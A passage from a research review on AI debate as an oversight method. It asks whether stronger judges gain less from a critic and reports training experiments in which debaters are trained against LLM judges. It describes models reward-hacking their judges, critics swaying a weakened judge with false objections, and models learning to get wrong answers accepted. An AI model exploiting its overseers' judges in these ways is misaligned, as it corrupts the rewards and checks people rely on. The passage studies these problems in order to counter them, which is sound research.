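Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing pairings that differ in everything. Elasky and colleagues also ran a cleaner test on the coding task, in which they changed only the judge. They kept every solution and speech by Qwen3.5-122B and replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B itself, using both the original judge prompt and the simpler one.

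| Judge | Prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 (not significant) |

The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one when neither had a critic, but hardly any better when both did. Debate's gain was about three-quarters smaller with the stronger judge under either prompt. The debates were the same for both judges, so the gain shrank because the stronger judge could find more of the critic's points on its own.

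This looks like a ceiling effect, but the ceiling is not the top of the scale. Debate scores stopped at about 0.84, close to the critic's own score of about 0.86, with plenty of mistakes left to correct. A judge that relies on the critic can't do much better than the critic does. For such a judge, with *C* as the critic's macro-F1 and *J* as the judge's when it sees only the solution,

gain over seeing the solution alone ≈ *C* − *J*

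The gain over consultancy is usually similar, but it is larger when consultancy makes the judge too agreeable, as it did in mathematics.

A critic can also help a judge that is the same model. Seeing the critic's first assessment along with the solution, rather than the solution alone, raised the upgraded judge's score by 4.6 points with the original prompt and 5.7 with the simpler one. Both gains were significant. One reason may be that a second attempt at the same check sometimes catches what the first missed. Another is that the critic had its own instructions, which may have suited the task better. In either case, the critic added something the judge lacked on that occasion without having more knowledge or ability in general.

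The formula does not cover the loss that Kenton and colleagues found when Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself, because the debaters were assigned their answers and so gave the judge no honest opinion to adopt. Debate may not have helped there because the debaters knew no more than the judge, but that doesn't explain why the judge did worse with debate.

If the formula holds, a better judge gains less from debate only when the debaters stay the same. Suppose the critic scores 0.85 and the judge scores 0.70 alone, for a gain of about 15 points. If the judge improves to 0.80 and the critic doesn't improve, the gain falls to 5. If the critic also improves to 0.95, the gain is still 15. In an experiment that gives every judge the same debaters, debate would therefore help more capable judges less, even if each new generation of judges, paired with equally improved debaters,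 would benefit as much as the last.

The second half of that prediction has little direct support yet. The pairings of Gemini and Claude models were among the most capable in the study and had large gains, but they also faced the harder task, which left their judges more to learn. A fair test would follow successive generations of critics and judges on the same problems and keep the gap between critic and judge constant. The problems would also have to be hard enough for the critics to stay ahead of the judges as both improved.

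## Does the pattern hold when debaters are trained against the judge?

The pattern partly holds. When researchers used a judge's verdicts to train models, a weakened judge again gained more from an extra round of debate. But training also exposes faults in a judge that ordinary answers don't, so a judge that gains little from a single debate may gain more when its verdicts train a model. The evidence is thin, because only one experiment weakened a judge and kept everything else the same during full training, and the others are smaller or use easier tasks.

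### Why one-off judging may understate debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Copies of a model would debate each other and learn from the judge's verdicts. Most of the experiments so far used existing models without training them further, and scored the judge's verdicts. Even Elasky and colleagues, who wanted better training rewards, tested verdicts on solutions from models that had never trained against that judge.

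In a post about their paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers explain that they keep only the model's first answer after training, so users never see the critic or the rebuttals. Debate training therefore succeeds if it makes the model's answers more accurate, and the judge's accuracy matters only if it contributes to that.

A judge can train a model to answer correctly only if right answers get more reward than wrong ones. This difference is Youden's J, the share of right answers the judge accepts (*t*) minus the share of wrong ones it accepts (*f*).

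In an invented example with a capable judge, *t* starts at 0.95 and *f* at 0.15, and a critic lowers *f* to 0.10. Debate then raises the extra reward from 0.80 to 0.85, which hardly justifies adding a critic. But during training the model moves towards whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers the judge fails to catch. If *f* climbs to 0.80 without a critic but only to 0.25 with one, the extra reward becomes 0.15 without debate and 0.70 with it. A one-off test on ordinary answers would have detected only the initial difference of 0.05.

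Researchers call this problem reward hacking. The model's reward rises because it has learned to exploit the judge's errors, while its real performance stalls or falls. The DeepMind team suspects that, with strong enough training, a model will find the flaws of any fixed judge, however intelligent. One reason may be that a model can exploit the same flaw on many questions, while it has to adapt its mathematical skill to each problem. In the team's experiments, the rewards that models earned from a judge carried over to new problems better than those from an answer key.

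### Training against a weaker Gemini judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, shares several authors with the 2024 comparison of four judges. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train.

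The same model learned to play both proposer and critic. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic replied in at most 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. Each role's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The researchers also trained a model directly on the true answers, as an approximate upper limit.

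| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point difference in peak accuracy probably understates the benefit of debate. After its peak, the baseline model became less accurate while the judge's rewards kept rising, whereas accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. The researchers could find each peak because they had the true answers, but a developer who needs a judge usually doesn't have them and so can't tell when to stop training.

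To follow the judge's own performance, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let *a* be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *b* the wrong ones it rejects, *c* the wrong ones it accepts and *d* the right ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (*ab* − *cd*) ÷ √[(*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of about 0. For example, if a judge sees 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones, and accepts 65 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, it is 80% accurate and has an MCC of 0.49. If training teaches the model to get nearly everything accepted, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and reject only 3 wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall only to 72%, but its MCC would fall to 0.20. In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed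 stable for much longer with one.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the new problems itself. The model it supervised started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. So the debaters began with no general advantage over the judge but gained one during training, which a test of the starting models would have missed.

The size of the benefit is uncertain, partly because the researchers ran the baseline three times and debate four times but trained only once on true answers. If the upper limit were at the bottom of its estimated range, 75.9%, debate would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. The reported 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak is too high, as the researchers acknowledge, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

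The debate models also learned more slowly. The team cut their learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The judge may therefore have stayed stable partly because the models were optimized less strongly against it, though that wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

### The same judge with its reasoning removed

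To test whether extra rounds help more when the judge can't solve the problems itself, the researchers kept Flash Lite as the judge but turned off the reasoning it normally does before answering and limited its reply to under 50 words. They trained models with no critic, with one critique, and with a critique followed by the proposer's rebuttal.

| Judge | Effect of adding a critique | Effect of then adding a rebuttal |
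|---|---|---|
| Standard | MCC more stable, higher peak accuracy | No advantage in preliminary runs |
| Weakened | MCC more stable, higher accuracy | MCC more stable again, higher accuracy |

The weakened judge was much easier to exploit than the standard one when both saw a single critique. When the weakened judge also saw the rebuttal, it trained a model nearly as accurate as the one the standard judge trained with a critique alone. In that comparison, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but fell at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more for the trained model than how good the judge is at the start.

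This experiment changes the judge's ability more directly than any other experiment on debate. The two judges had the same knowledge, came from the same developer and supervised the same starting model, so differences between model families can't explain the result. The result supports the idea that weaker judges benefit more from extra debate.

However, the result concerns the rebuttal, and debate as a whole also helped the standard judge. To show that debate helps capable judges less, we would need to compare how much the first critique helped each judge. The paper gives peak accuracies only for the standard judge and plots the weakened judge's results as curves.

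Removing a model's reasoning stops it from solving problems, but it also makes the model worse at following arguments and widens the gap between judge and debaters. The experiment can't separate these effects. It also included only two levels of ability, and even the weakened Flash Lite may follow arguments better than Gemma 7B, which gained nothing from debate in 2024.

The protocols also differed in how much they trained the opening solution. The team trained on one randomly chosen turn per problem, so the opening solution received about half of the training when the protocol included a critique and a third when it also included a rebuttal. This gave the model less practice at pleasing the judge with that turn, which could explain part of the slower decline in MCC.

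Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from rebuttals in one-off verdicts, but their training transcripts suggest why a weak judge might need rebuttals during training. The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and false objections easily swayed the weakened judge. When that judge also saw a rebuttal, it focused more on the mathematics. The standard judge already worked through the solution and critique step by step, so it needed the proposer's defence less.

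The team's default instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic that the team had told to attack. Debate still helped, even though the judge could no longer rely on the critic to be honest.

A critic's knowledge also did not automatically help the judge. In a separate test, the researchers trained a critic on true answers while keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

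The word limit on critiques also affects these results. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge. The DeepMind team thinks this probably happens by default when developers train debaters without such restrictions. But a short critique may leave out an explanation that a capable judge could have used, so the limit may hide some of the benefit debate could bring to stronger judges.

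### When the stronger judge is already almost perfect

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its work with a concurrent project that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B debaters on MATH, an older collection of competition problems. With the project's main judge, the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, models trained by debate solved more problems than a model trained without a critic, but fewer than one trained on true answers. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' starting model, the different methods produced similar results.

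Debate appears to help the more capable judge less here, but the result is consistent with a ceiling effect because the task was nearly saturated, meaning that the models had little left to learn on it. At the start of training, the stronger judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, so training on its verdicts was close to training on true answers and left a critic almost nothing to correct. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how much the same judge would gain from debate on harder problems.

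The debaters had largely mastered the problems as well. The DeepMind team thinks this is why the project limited the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text), which made them artificially weak. Some of the improvement during training may therefore have come from learning to fit a solution within that limit. The plots show a single training run for each method and judge, so small differences between runs mean little.

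In this project the critic learned to exploit both judges, though more slowly and less severely with the stronger one. The judges rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer kept improving. This is possible because the proposer can learn as long as correct solutions earn more reward on average than wrong ones. If a judge went from accepting 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones to accepting 30% and 10%, it would still accept correct solutions more often.

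The DeepMind team saw something similar when it told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debate, but the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy because it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. A fall in judge accuracy during training therefore does not by itself show that debate has failed.

### Selecting answers instead of training

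Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew *n* solutions and kept the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom among *N*, the chance of choosing it is

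(*r* ÷ *N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1) ÷ *N*)^*n*

With 50 solutions, the one the judge rates highest has a 2% chance of being chosen with a single draw and an 18% chance with ten. Increasing the number of draws, *n*, simulates harder training against the judge, and the researchers could strengthen the critic in the same way.

The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which gave a one-word verdict without reasoning. On programming problems with no critic, stronger selection made the chosen solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed the decline in correctness. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and on visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

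The group then let the judge reason before giving its verdict on the programming problems. This raised accuracy mainly when there was no critic, and changed it little when there was one. Because the baseline improved, debate's advantage shrank as the judge became more capable. Some advantage remained, since the extra turns from the critic and proposer still helped more than the judge's own reasoning did.

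This result agrees with the weakened-judge experiment, which changed the judge's ability in the opposite direction, but the test was small. It covered ten programming problems, and the researchers chose questions that Sonnet often got wrong. They also noticed that accuracy was close to its maximum on two of the three kinds of task once they had added a critic and a rebuttal, so a better judge may have had little room to show an improvement with debate.

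The two teams disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Arcadia's results, a critic that simply followed its instructions did about as well as a strengthened one. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, a fixed critic gave results no better than the baseline, and the team concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Both findings could be right, because choosing the best of ten answers applies only mild pressure, while long training gives the proposer time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only under such training.

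### Earlier training on hidden-text questions

Arnesen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training can make debates more useful to a judge. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to argue about stories the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had first trained on people's verdicts, partly to stop it from agreeing too readily with a lone consultant. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with trained debaters than with untrained ones. Training consultants to be more persuasive did not clearly change its accuracy.

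Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of ordinary consultancies. Double consultancy reached 75%, but its consultants had learned to argue without an opponent. The researchers think training against an opponent may have discouraged debaters from exploiting the judge.

Results from a second judge give some support to this. Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge, assess the same models. Debaters that won more often with the original judge also won more often with GPT-4o (the correlation was 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, so more of what they had learned worked only on the judge they trained against. The trained debaters also quoted about twice as much of the story as before training, which would help any judge that couldn't read the story.

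The study trained debaters against only one judge and doesn't report that judge's unaided score, so it doesn't show whether a better judge would have gained less from debate. The debaters were smaller and generally weaker than the judge but, unlike the judge, had access to the story.

### The judge's ability or its distance from the model

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) examines whether a judge's own ability or its lead over the model it supervises matters more. The study involved no debate. Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 pairings.

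Wang measured each judge's quality by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The judge's lead over the model combined this AUC with the model's own accuracy. To measure exploitation, Wang tracked the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, *f*, from its starting value *f*₀:

fooled fraction = (*f* − *f*₀) ÷ (1 − *f*₀)

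This measure is 0 if the judge is no easier to fool than at the start, and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. Across the pairings, its value late in training was lower when the judge's AUC was higher (rank correlation −0.69). Its correlation with the judge's lead was weaker (−0.30), and the true correlation could easily be zero.

Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance also suggest that how easily a judge is fooled depends on its own ability rather than its lead over the model it supervises. In one, a 3-billion-parameter judge supervised the smaller model, and a 7-billion-parameter judge supervised the larger one. The smaller judge had the bigger lead, so it should have been harder to fool if the lead were what counted. Instead, its fooled fraction reached one half about 3.5 times sooner and later settled at 0.82, compared with 0.41 for the larger judge.

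The evidence favours the judge's ability as the explanation, but Wang couldn't formally separate it from the other explanation with only 12 pairings, most of which had just two to four training runs.

The figures for three Qwen2.5 judges supervising the smaller model show what a critic might have to prevent.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Rise |
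|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 54 points |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 60 points |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 31 points |

Nobody added a critic to these runs, so we can only calculate how much one could have helped. If a critic had kept each judge at its starting level, the middle judge would have gained the most and the best judge the least. One-off experiments also often find that the best judge gains least. But even the best judge came to accept nearly three times as large a share of wrong answers as before, so a test on ordinary answers would greatly understate how much a critic could help it. The weakest judge might have gained less than this calculation suggests, because it might not have understood a critic.

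Size alone is a poor guide to how well a judge resists being fooled. Judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three developers had fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same model. The study also provides little evidence about the situation debate is meant for, where the judge is clearly weaker than the model it supervises, because only one judge was smaller than its model and the two solved about the same share of the problems.
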